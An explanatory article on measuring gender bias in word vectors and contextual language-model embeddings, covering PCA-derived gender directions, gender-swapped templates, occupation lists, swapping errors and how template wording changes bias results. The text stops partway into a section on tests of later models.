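# Measuring gender bias in contextual language-model embeddings with gender-swapped templates and principal component analysis

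## Word vectors, contextual embeddings and the original gender direction

Language models represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. They learn these vectors during training from how people use words in a very large body of text, so the vectors reflect more than dictionary meaning. If the text mentions nurses mostly alongside women and plumbers mostly alongside men, the vectors for "nurse" and "plumber" tend to differ in the same way as the vectors for "woman" and "man". Researchers call this a gender association, or a gender bias when the word's meaning doesn't involve gender. Since the mid-2010s, they have developed several geometric methods for measuring it.

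One of these methods uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered word, such as "The woman is a nurse" and "The man is a nurse". A researcher feeds both sentences to a language model and subtracts the vector it computes for "man" from the one it computes for "woman" to get a difference vector. Other gendered pairs, such as "mother" and "father" or "she" and "he", yield more difference vectors. Principal component analysis then finds the single direction along which these vectors mostly lie, which is called the gender direction. The researcher measures where the vectors for "nurse", "plumber", "teacher" and any other words of interest fall along this direction. Words towards the female end get positive scores, and words towards the male end get negative ones.

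Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, 2016) developed the part of this procedure that finds the gender direction, for an older kind of word vector that is the same in every sentence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, 2019) used gender-swapped sentences to apply that method to ELMo, an early language model whose vectors depend on the sentence.

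### Vectors, projections and principal components

A vector of two numbers is an arrow on a sheet of paper from the origin to the point with those coordinates. A vector of 300 numbers is an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

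Researchers usually scale every word vector to length 1 first. *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, explains that a vector's raw length can depend on how often the word occurs in the training text. Scaling removes this effect without changing the vector's direction. For vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine similarity.

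A direction is also a vector, written g here, with length 1. The projection score of a word w is the dot product w · g, which measures how far the word's vector extends along g. In an invented example with two-number vectors, "woman" is (0.8, 0.6) and "man" is (0, 1). Their difference is (0.8, −0.4), which has length 0.894, and dividing by that length gives g = (0.894, −0.447). If "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), its projection score is 0.6 × 0.894 − 0.8 × 0.447, or about 0.18. If "plumber" is (0.28, 0.96), its score is about −0.18.

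The projection score onto one pair's difference is also the word's similarity to "woman" minus its similarity to "man", rescaled, because w · (woman − man) equals w · woman minus w · man. In the example, "nurse" has a cosine of 0.96 with "woman" and 0.80 with "man". Both are high, and neither means much alone, since nurses, women and men are all people. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise argued that unequal closeness to "woman" and "man" is a sign of bias, while closeness to "woman" alone is not.

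A single word pair gives an unreliable estimate of the gender direction, so the method combines several pairs using principal component analysis (PCA). Given a set of vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, PCA finds the direction u that maximizes the sum of the squared projections, Σ (u · xᵢ)², and this direction is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction at right angles to all the earlier ones that accounts for the most remaining variation. A component's explained variance is the share of the total variation that lies along it. If ten difference vectors were parallel, the first component would have an explained variance of 100%. If they were equal in length and all at right angles to one another, there would be ten components with 10% each and no reason to prefer any of them.

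PCA ordinarily begins by subtracting the mean of the vectors, which can remove the gender direction when the inputs are difference vectors. PCA also doesn't determine which end of a component is female, so the researcher has to fix the sign. Responsibly, an open-source Python toolkit that reimplements the 2016 method, does this with two reference words, one for the positive end and one for the negative end. It flips the component if the positive word's vector minus the negative word's vector has a negative projection onto it.

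The method for measuring gender in word vectors has changed little in ten years. It subtracts the vectors of paired words, runs PCA on the differences to find a gender direction, and projects other vectors onto that direction. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) applies this method to three well-known sets of word vectors, and *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of the language model BERT, describes the gender direction in the same way.

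### Static vectors and contextual embeddings

The word vectors of 2016 were static. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe process a large collection of text once and assign each word one fixed list of numbers. Word2vec trains a small neural network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and the network's internal weights become the vectors. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. The vectors therefore also reflect any opinions and habits that influenced which words were used together.

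A single static vector also represents every sense of a word. The vector for "man" combines its uses as a noun for an adult male, a noun for humanity, an exclamation and a verb, as in "to man a station".

A language model such as ELMo, BERT or GPT-2 computes a new vector, called a contextual embedding, each time a word occurs. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, gives the example of "dog" in "A panda dog is running on the road" and "A dog is trying ...". A static model uses the same vector for "dog" in both sentences, while a contextual model computes a different one for each. The contextual model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Every layer then recalculates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens in the sentence. ELMo has two such layers, and the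 versions of BERT and GPT-2 that Ethayarajh studied have twelve. Each occurrence of a single-token word therefore has thirteen vectors in that version of BERT, including the starting vector, and a researcher has to choose among them.

Models differ in which surrounding words can affect a word's vector. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace this difference to training. BERT learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, so each word's vector can depend on the whole sentence. A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 learns to predict the next word from the words so far, so each vector can depend only on the word itself and those before it. ELMo combines a left-to-right model with a right-to-left one, so its vectors also reflect both sides. This difference matters for measuring gender bias. In "The nurse lost her keys", replacing "her"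 with "his" can change a BERT-style vector for "nurse" but not a GPT-style one, because the pronoun comes after "nurse".

Ethayarajh measured how much a word's vector changes with context. For each word that occurred in at least five different contexts, the study calculated how much of the variation among a model's vectors for that word a single fixed vector could explain. After a correction described below, the average was under 5% in every layer of all three models. Vectors for the same word also became less similar in the upper layers. Even the best static vector would therefore be a poor substitute for a contextual one, and a measurement designed for static vectors cannot be assumed to work on contextual ones.

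The correction is needed because Ethayarajh found that contextual vectors lie in a narrow cone, which affects every cosine between them. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have a cosine near 0. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine that would indicate closely related words in an evenly spread set of vectors can therefore be ordinary in GPT-2.

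### Ten gender pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with a public set of word2vec vectors, trained on Google News articles, that covers 3 million English words and phrases in 300 dimensions. They took the 50,000 most frequent entries and removed any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation or had twenty or more characters, which left 26,377. They scaled each vector to length 1. They remarked that one might have hoped news text would show little gender bias, since many of its authors are professional journalists.

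The vector difference between two paired gendered words reflects more than gender, so "grandmother" minus "grandfather" is not parallel to "gal" minus "guy". Different pairs carry different associations, some words have unrelated senses, as when a law grandfathers in an old exemption, and finite text adds noise to the counts. The researchers therefore chose ten pairs and looked for what their differences have in common.

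To check that the pairs matched ordinary ideas of gender, they asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to list words that are male or female by definition and, separately, by stereotype. They kept the 50 most frequent female and the 50 most frequent male suggestions from each list. They then used each pair as a crude classifier, labeling a word female if its vector was closer to the female member of the pair.

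| Pair | Correct on words gendered by definition | Correct on words gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she – he | 92% | 89% |
| her – his | 84% | 87% |
| woman – man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary – John | 75% | 87% |
| herself – himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter – son | 93% | 91% |
| mother – father | 91% | 85% |
| gal – guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl – boy | 90% | 86% |
| female – male | 84% | 75% |

The pairs classify stereotypically gendered words nearly as well as words gendered by definition, and "Mary" and "John" do better on the stereotypical words. This is evidence of bias, since a vector space that held only definitional gender would give such a classifier little basis for sorting words like "sewing" and "football". It also means that the pairs do not isolate definitional gender from the stereotypes associated with it.

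Bolukbasi and colleagues then ran PCA on the ten difference vectors, each scaled to length 1. The first component explained around 60% of the variance, according to Dwyer and colleagues, and each of the others explained far less. Because PCA returns a first component even from noise, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a control. They drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, computed the explained variances, and averaged the result over 1,000 draws. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, and their explained variance fell slowly and evenly from one component to the next. The ten gender differences therefore share something that ten random vectors do not. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the first component as the gender direction g.

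*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) reports a stricter comparison than one using random vectors alone, which are not words. It tests male–female pairs alongside pairs of one gendered word and one random word, pairs of two random words, and random unit vectors. It concludes that there is roughly one important gender direction and that the remaining dimensions are no different from chance. Neither control can separate gender from anything else that distinguishes the female term from the male term in every pair. For example, if the male terms were always more frequent, some of that frequency difference could end up in g.

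The paper's text describes a PCA of the difference vectors, but the released code uses each word's deviation from the midpoint of its pair, as a comment in the Responsibly source notes. The formal version of the algorithm also uses midpoints, and it allows sets of more than two words and a subspace of several directions. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) shows that this version also amounts to PCA on a particular matrix, and states the underlying assumption that gender bias lies in a linear subspace.

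### Occupations and analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues first examined occupations using only the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". They preferred these pronouns to "woman" and "man" because they are frequent and have fewer other meanings. They excluded words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling indicates gender. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect.

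They then compared these positions with human judgment. Ten US-based crowd workers marked each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, which gave every word a rating from 0 to 10. The researchers asked workers what their culture believes rather than what they believed themselves, because stereotypes are more consistent from person to person. The rank correlation between ratings and projection scores was 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. The researchers call this strong, but moderate would be fairer. US stereotypes partly predict how the vectors order occupations, but a good deal of the ordering comes from elsewhere.

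A second comparison was between the Google News vectors and GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl. The rank correlation of the occupation scores was 0.81. The two sets came from different algorithms and different text but gave much the same ordering, so the result is not a quirk of word2vec or of one news corpus. The correlation does not establish what the scores mean, however, because any source of error common to both sets would also raise it.

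The paper's title comes from an analogy test. Vector arithmetic can solve puzzles such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", and the same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". To examine this systematically, the researchers used a program to generate word pairs x and y such that "she" is to x as "he" is to y. The program scored each candidate pair by the cosine between x − y and "she" − "he", and discarded pairs whose vectors were more than 1 apart, which for vectors of length 1 means an angle of more than 60 degrees. Without that limit, the program tends to match a word with something extreme and unrelated.

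Ten workers judged each of the top 150 analogies. At least five saw a gender stereotype in 29 of them (19%), and at least five judged 72 appropriate. All ten saw a stereotype in midwife–doctor, and nine saw one in sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. The appropriate analogies included queen–king and sister–brother.

The analogy figures are weaker evidence than the projections. The program cannot return the same word on both sides, so "she is to doctor as he is to doctor" is impossible even if the vectors are neutral. The Responsibly documentation warns that this restriction can artificially produce biased pairs, citing *Fair is Better than Sensational: Man is to Doctor as Woman is to Doctor* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019). The projection scores do not have this problem, because an occupation can score zero.

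### Definition, association and the direct-bias formula

The method depends on distinguishing words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", from words that are gendered only by association, such as "nurse". Any sensible gender direction should place "mother" on the female side and "nurse" on neither side, so the same projection score is correct for "mother" but biased for "nurse".

Separating gender-specific words from neutral ones takes human judgment as well as geometry. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female", "husband" or "sister", reviewed the results by hand, and classed 218 of their 26,377 words as gender-specific. They counted doubtful cases as neutral, including items of clothing, since people of any gender can wear them. They acknowledged that the choice is subjective, since there are bearded women, and nursing a baby differs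 from nursing as a profession. The final list contains "ballerina" and "handyman", which another compiler might well have left off. To cover all 3 million entries, they trained a linear classifier on this list, which brought the total to 6,449 gender-specific entries. Dwyer and colleagues object that this is circular, because the classifier learns from the same vectors that the researchers suspect of bias, so it may label a strongly stereotyped word as gender-specific by definition.

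With a set N of neutral words and the direction g in hand, the paper defines the direct bias of a set of word vectors as

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over every word w in N.

The measure takes the absolute value of the cosine between each neutral word and the gender direction, raises it to the power c, and averages the results. Using the absolute value keeps a female-leaning "nurse" from cancelling out a male-leaning "captain". The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. When c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its absolute cosine, but when c = 0, every word that leans at all counts as 1. The researchers thought c = 0 suited cases like college admissions, where even a faint preference would be unacceptable.

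For 327 occupations and c = 1, the direct bias of the Google News vectors was 0.08. Responsibly gives 0.073 for the full set of Google News vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues took their figure as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial component along g, but it is hard to interpret alone. A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, and whether that is a lot depends on what a random direction would give. The average also hides the spread, since a few extreme occupations and many mild ones can produce the same number. Later papers gave the formula a larger role, but *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) notes that the original researchers used it only as a preliminary demonstration that bias was present, not to judge their own remedy.

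The word "male" has a positive score on g, which puts it on the female side, though its score is lower than that of "female". The researchers guessed that this comes from phrases such as "male nurse", since writers tend to state gender where it is unexpected. The same habit makes simple counts misleading, because "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", yet the vector for "nurse" leans female. A score of zero on the gender direction is therefore not guaranteed to be neutral. Differences between words, or between two members of a pair, are safer to interpret than the sign of one score.

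Direct bias is the relation between a neutral word and gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues also described indirect bias, in which gender affects the relation between two neutral words. For example, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, they removed the component along g from both words, rescaled the remainders to length 1, recomputed the similarity, and expressed the drop as a share of the original. The share was 67% for "softball" and "receptionist" and 35% for "softball" and "waitress". It was −1% for "softball" and "pitcher", as expected, since pitchers play softball. There is no independent measure of how much of a similarity is due to gender, so these percentages are only as reliable as g.

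### Neutralize and equalize

The purpose of measuring the bias in the 2016 paper was to remove it. The main remedy has two steps. Neutralizing subtracts each neutral word's component along g from its vector and rescales the result to length 1, so that "nurse" scores exactly zero. Equalizing adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g and are equally far from zero on opposite sides. Afterwards, a neutral word such as "babysit" is equally far from both.

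The share of generated analogies that a majority of workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, and performance on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. Direct bias necessarily falls to zero, because neutralizing removes the quantity that the formula measures. Later work recovered gender from what remained of the vectors.

### When every sentence gives a new vector

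With static vectors, swapping "she" for "he" in a sentence does not change the vector for "nurse". With contextual embeddings it can, so there are two quantities to measure. Suppose "nurse" has a projection score of 0.30 in the female version of a sentence and 0.06 in the male version. The difference, 0.24, is the swap effect, which measures how much the gender stated in the sentence affects the occupation word's score. The mean, 0.18, is the average score, which measures the gender lean that "nurse" has apart from the stated gender. A model that tracks which person each word refers to should show some swap effect, and this is not stereotyping. The average score is closer to what Bolukbasi and colleagues measured.

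Zhao and colleagues found this division in ELMo. They took 400 sentences containing gendered words, swapped the gender, and ran PCA on the differences between each occupation word's vectors in the original and swapped sentences. They found two dominant components, compared with one for the static vectors. The first appeared to separate female from male contexts, and the second to separate occupations such as nurse and cashier from those such as lawyer and developer.

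The 2016 researchers had a single embedding space and one gender direction. A twelve-layer model has a different space at each layer, and a direction found in one may not fit another, so *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020) runs a separate PCA for every layer.

Dwyer and colleagues fed BERT and GPT-2 single words without a surrounding sentence and treated the outputs as static vectors. They tested gender and five other characteristics, and almost all of the words that came out as most biased had no visible connection with the characteristic. On the disability direction in GPT-2, for example, the extremes included "quartered" and "angering" at one end and "excavators" and "excited" at the other. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the direction failed to capture the characteristic, possibly because these models are built to process words in context.

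The problem would not have been visible from explained variance. GPT-2 was the only one of the six sets of vectors in which any first component explained more than 40% of the variance, and its results were among the hardest to interpret. Ethayarajh's measurements suggest a possible reason. In GPT-2, a single direction accounts for much of the variation among words of any kind, so a dominant component is much weaker evidence of gender there than in word2vec.

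## Writing templates and swapping gender terms

A word has a contextual embedding only within a sentence, so the procedure starts with pairs of sentences that differ in gender and, ideally, in nothing else. Researchers can write these pairs from templates, which are sentences with slots to fill, such as "[PERSON] is a [OCCUPATION]", or they can take existing sentences and swap the gendered words. Any other difference between the paired sentences also affects the difference vectors, and researchers may mistake its effect for gender.

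### Hand-written and natural sentences

Templates put every profession in the same sentences, so a difference between "nurse" and "plumber" cannot come from the surrounding words, as it could if the sentences were taken from ordinary text. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020), a study of BERT, uses five templates, including "[PERSON] works as a [PROFESSION]" and "[PERSON] wants to become a [PROFESSION]". Filling them with 18 person terms and 60 professions produced 5,400 English sentences.

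However, templates are unlike most writing. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) point out in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* that templates tend to be very short and convey a single idea. Most studies use few of them, often fewer than ten, and it is often unclear why the researchers chose those frames and that phrasing.

Natural sentences are more varied than templates. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 sentences from English Wikipedia for each gendered word and made a gender-swapped copy of each sentence. The vectors for "she" and "he" are therefore averaged over the same 6,000 contexts, half of which originally contained "she" and half "he".

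Swapping does not remove every imbalance in the source text. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) examined OntoNotes, the annotated text collection from which Zhao and colleagues drew their 400 sentences for ELMo. Among phrases headed by a gendered pronoun, over 80% referred to males, and male mentions were more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title. Swapping gives each sentence a male and a female version, but most of the sentences still describe situations that people originally wrote about men.

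Natural text also lacks many of the combinations a researcher needs. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) searched translation datasets for sentences that contained one of 60 occupations and a gendered term. It found more than 3,200 sentences with "he" or "she" and about as many with "his" or "her", but few with a common first name. The researchers therefore repeated each sentence that had a common first name, using all 29 of their name pairs, which in effect turned natural sentences into templates.

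A language model can also write the templates. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, gave ChatGPT one example to imitate and had three people correct the output, which yielded 837 distinct sentences. This method is quick, but the templates may reflect the stereotypes of the model that wrote them.

### The gendered word and the occupation word

One way to compare "My mother is a nurse" with "My father is a nurse" is to subtract the vector for "father" from the vector for "mother". An and colleagues used such differences to find the gender direction.

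The other comparison subtracts the two vectors for "nurse", as Zhao and colleagues did with their occupation words. Here the word is the same in both sentences, so the whole difference comes from the context.

Researchers commonly find the gender direction from the gendered words and then score the occupations on it. A direction found from the occupation vectors instead describes how stating a gender changes the vector of a nearby word, and it may differ from the direction that separates "mother" from "father".

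The position of the swapped word also matters. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses 20 frames like "The [OCCUPATION] ran because he was late" and four like "He is a [OCCUPATION]". In a GPT-style model, swapping a pronoun that comes after the occupation always has exactly zero effect on the occupation's embedding.

### A small set built by hand

A hypothetical set of 4 frames, 10 gender pairs and 20 occupations produces 4 × 10 × 20 = 800 sentence pairs, or 1,600 sentences.

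| Slot | Entries |
|---|---|
| Frames | [PERSON] is a [OCCUPATION]; [PERSON] works as a [OCCUPATION]; [PERSON] trained as a [OCCUPATION]; [PERSON] has been a [OCCUPATION] for ten years |
| Gender pairs | she – he; the woman – the man; my mother – my father; my daughter – my son; my sister – my brother; my wife – my husband; my aunt – my uncle; my niece – my nephew; my grandmother – my grandfather; my girlfriend – my boyfriend |
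| Occupations held mostly by women in the US | nurse, receptionist, secretary, hairdresser, librarian, dietitian, housekeeper |
| Occupations held mostly by men in the US | plumber, carpenter, electrician, mechanic, roofer, pilot, firefighter |
| More mixed occupations | accountant, editor, photographer, pharmacist, bartender, judge |

The program that fills the slots has to change "a" to "an" before "electrician", "accountant" and "editor". Each occupation appears in 40 sentence pairs, each gender pair in 80 and each frame in 200.

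The 800 pairs are not independent observations, because one peculiar frame affects 200 of them. The problem is worse for the gendered words in a GPT-style model. All four frames begin with the person, so the vector for "mother" is the same whatever frame and occupation follow. The 800 pairs therefore yield only ten distinct difference vectors for the gendered words. Adding frames with varied openings, such as "Last year we learned that [PERSON] is a [OCCUPATION]", would increase that number.

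### Pronouns, nouns, kinship terms and names

Every kind of gendered term has associations besides gender. Kinship terms state gender clearly, but "mother" may be more closely tied to childcare than "father", in which case the direction partly measures childcare. "My wife" and "my husband" also suggest different things about the speaker. Bartl and colleagues left out "this girl" and "this boy" because children seldom appear in sentences about jobs and people often call grown women girls but less often call grown men boys.

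The choice of gender terms can change what the direction measures. Sedoc and Ungar found that names and pronouns can yield different directions in contextual embeddings, and that some of these capture an unintended quality such as age. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021), a study of the word lists used to measure bias, cites this finding.

Repeating the analysis with each kind of term is a sensible check, and *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) does this for models that process both images and text. Its main list has 21 female and 21 male terms. One alternative list contains only pronouns and role nouns, mostly kinship terms, and another contains only first names. The main list doesn't divide into pairs, because "pregnant" has no male counterpart and "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". Such a list can be used to compare group averages,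 but PCA on difference vectors needs matched pairs.

First names are hard to pair because they vary in how strongly they indicate gender. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) matched names using US Social Security records of names and genders. Matching by frequency alone could pair "Taylor", used for both women and men, with the strongly male "John". Matching by gender alone could pair the very common "James" with the rare "Sybil". Their algorithm therefore matched the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender on both properties. Names also indicate ethnicity, so An and colleagues sampled their 470 names from four racial and ethnic groups.

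The words used to define the direction should not also be scored on it. If "waitress" and "waiter" help define the direction, a high score for "waitress" is largely a result of how the direction was built. An and colleagues wanted to score first names, so they removed the pair "Mary" and "John" from the ten pairs of the 2016 study and used the other nine.

### Occupations, other roles and controls

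Occupation lists usually label jobs as female or male. Bolukbasi and colleagues based their labels on crowd workers' answers about stereotypes. Bartl and colleagues used 2019 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They considered only jobs with more than 50,000 workers and chose the 20 with the highest share of women (88.3% to 98.7%), the 20 with the lowest (0.7% to 3.3%) and 20 near parity (48.5% to 53.3%). A model's scores can match people's beliefs about a job better than the actual share of women in it, or the reverse.

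Jobs held by roughly equal numbers of women and men are especially informative, because a model that only reflected the workforce would associate them with neither gender. Bartl and colleagues found that BERT treated these jobs much like the male-dominated ones, which a list of only strongly female and strongly male jobs would not have revealed.

Official job titles often need shortening. Bartl and colleagues shortened "Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" to "bookkeeper", partly to make the word more likely to be in BERT's vocabulary. Shortening can also make a title ambiguous. One of their male-dominated jobs was "taper", a construction worker who tapes the joints between wall panels, but the word more often means to narrow towards a point. "Taper" was the only job in its group that didn't fit the group's pattern.

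Researchers also copy word lists from one another. Antoniak and Mimno examined 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement and found that seven reused words from earlier studies. Two took words from population statistics and two from crowd workers. Reusing lists makes studies comparable but also spreads mistakes. Lu and colleagues intended their occupation list to be gender-neutral, but it includes "fisherman" and lists "attorney" twice.

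Social roles outside work, such as "parent", "caregiver" and "leader", need different frames from occupations. "My sister works as a leader" is odd, and "My mother is a parent" is true by definition, so pronouns and "is a" frames suit these roles better. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) go beyond roles, filling frames such as "My friend likes running" with hobbies, personality traits and colors as well as occupations.

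A neutral control shows how much the rest of the frame affects the prediction. Sabir and Sharma gave GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, the sentence "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by" and compared the probabilities of "him" and "her" as the next word. "Her" received 53% of the two words' combined probability. When the researchers replaced "The chef" with "Someone", its share rose to 65%. The frame therefore makes "her" more likely than "him" even without "chef", probably because of "recipe", and "chef" shifts the prediction towards "him". Without the control, a researcher would conclude from the 53% share that GPT-2 XL associates chefs with women.

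One useful control for projection scores is to put words such as "visitor" or "stranger" in the occupation slot. If "visitor" shows the same swap effect as "nurse", the effect reflects how the model carries gender information through the sentence rather than anything specific to nursing.

### Errors in swapping

English masculine and feminine pronouns do not match one to one. "Her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" and to "his" in "I saw her car". "His" corresponds to "her" in "his car" and to "hers" in "the car is his". A program that always replaces "her" with "his" turns "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of his". Lu and colleagues avoid this error by first labeling each word's part of speech, which separates the object pronoun from the possessive.

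Other words also have senses unrelated to gender, so a simple swap turns "man the station" into "woman the station" and "groom the horse" into "bride the horse". Many first names are also ordinary words, such as "Amber", "Rose" and "Mark", so Hall Maudslay and colleagues use software to recognize names before swapping any words.

A swap can also make a sentence false, as when "queen" becomes "king" in a sentence about Queen Elizabeth. Lu and colleagues therefore leave gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object to this rule because, in a passage about a successful executive named Tom, it leaves "he" in both the original and the copy. Lu and colleagues train models on both versions, so the rule strengthens the association between "he" and "executive" that the copying should weaken. In a measurement, the same rule would produce two identical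 sentences and a difference vector of zero, so the researcher has to drop the sentence or swap the name too.

Some swaps are grammatical but change more than gender. Lu and colleagues, for example, pair governor with matron, tutors with governesses, and bachelor with spinster, and the words in each pair also differ in status or tone. "My father is pregnant" is a very unlikely sentence, so the measured difference between it and "My mother is pregnant" may partly reflect how unlikely it is.

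Some occupation names are gendered. "My father is a waitress" contradicts itself, so a list of neutral occupations must omit "waitress" or replace it with "server". *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) lists role nouns in sets of three, such as firefighter, firewoman and fireman. The neutral word is not always an exact equivalent, as with meteorologist, weatherwoman and weatherman. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) provides 692 gender-marked terms with neutral replacements, including "assassin" for "hitman" and "hunter" for "huntsman". Its researchers wrote the replacements themselves because no official list existed.

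The two words in a pair should also be similarly common. Antoniak and Mimno cite a 2019 analysis by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, which showed that a widely used association test for static vectors requires paired words of similar frequency. Frequency also matters in contextual models because they often split rare words into several tokens. An and colleagues average the vectors of these tokens, but an average of three word pieces may differ from a single-token vector for reasons unrelated to gender. Using only pairs in which both words are single tokens avoids this problem but excludes rarer names and longer words.

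### Paraphrased templates

Seshadri and colleagues tested how much bias scores depend on wording. They took templates from earlier studies and changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, replaced words with synonyms or added phrases that didn't change the main content. Experts in language processing reviewed the new versions. The researchers then measured bias in RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, on four tasks.

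One task was to judge whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative feeling. Seven original templates had 40 variants. For each, the researchers tested whether sentences about men and women received significantly different scores. Thirteen of the 40 variants led to a different conclusion from their originals. A significant difference in favor of men disappeared in nine cases and reversed in one, and a new significant difference appeared in three.

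The largest changes came from a task in which the model fills in a hidden word. The researchers counted how many positive and negative traits the model associated more with male terms than with female ones.

| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE] | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| [TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE] | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| [TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE] | 6.09% | 2.74% |

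Changing "is" to "was" reverses the conclusion about which gender the model associates with most traits, so none of these templates alone can represent the model's general tendency.

Wording can also change which of two models looks more biased. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, altered two existing bias tests, including WinoGender, which checks whether a model links a pronoun to a different person when "he" becomes "she". SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, appeared less biased than a small question-answering model on the original sentences. It appeared more biased than that model when the researchers added an adjective before the occupation or a clause such as "who just returned from the beach" after the mention of the other person.

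The other test, BiasNLI, checks whether a model wrongly infers a person's gender from an occupation, for example by treating "The doctor bought a bagel" as evidence about whether a man bought one. Negating the verbs reduced the measured bias of an ELMo-based model from 41.64 to 13.40 and made it trade ranks with a RoBERTa model. Selvam and colleagues also drew 100 random samples, each with a tenth of the occupation list. The scores of three models overlapped so much that their order depended on which occupations the sample included.

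These experiments measured predictions rather than projections onto a gender direction, so their figures don't carry over directly. The underlying problem still applies because every other word in the template can affect the occupation's vector in a BERT-style model. Seshadri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Delobelle and colleagues, who found that different templates and ways of obtaining embeddings often give conflicting results.

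The choice of frame affects some scores more than others. If a frame adds the same amount to the projection of every occupation, that amount cancels when a researcher compares "nurse" with "plumber" in the same frame. It also cancels in the swap effect if it is the same in the female and male versions. It doesn't cancel in the average score of one occupation, so the sign of that score is especially sensitive to wording. If the frame affects "nurse" and "plumber" differently, that difference remains when the two are compared. In the set of 800 pairs, a researcher can check for this by calculating the scores separately for each of the four frames and reporting the range.

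### Changing the gender pairs

Antoniak and Mimno ran similar checks on the words that define the direction, often called seed words. They collected 178 lists from the 18 papers and tested them on static vectors trained on news articles, Wikipedia and book reviews. In one example, they used each of six lists of female terms to test whether reviews of romance novels or reviews of history books and biographies portray women more negatively. They found no significant difference between the genres with some lists and a large difference with others.

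The researchers also tested whether it matters how the words are paired. With the ten word pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues, the first principal component clearly dominated. When they shuffled the same 20 words into different pairs, matching "she" with "father", for example, no single component dominated. A strong first component for gender therefore depends on pairing words that are alike in other respects. For words about social class, however, shuffled pairs gave a stronger first component than the intended ones, so a strong first component alone cannot show that the pairs capture the intended concept.

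Even when word pairs are well matched, the gender direction derived from them can reflect the subject matter of the training text. In vectors trained on *New York Times* articles from April to June 2016, the female end of the direction included "herself", "she" and "pregnant". The male end included "himself", "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York Mets pitcher. Antoniak and Mimno expected their results to extend to contextual embeddings, which they did not test.

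### Tests on later models

Later models are also sensitive to wording. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested six open models released in 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They gave the models prompts describing people by physical attributes, such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender explicitly and whether they gave an instruction or plain text to continue.

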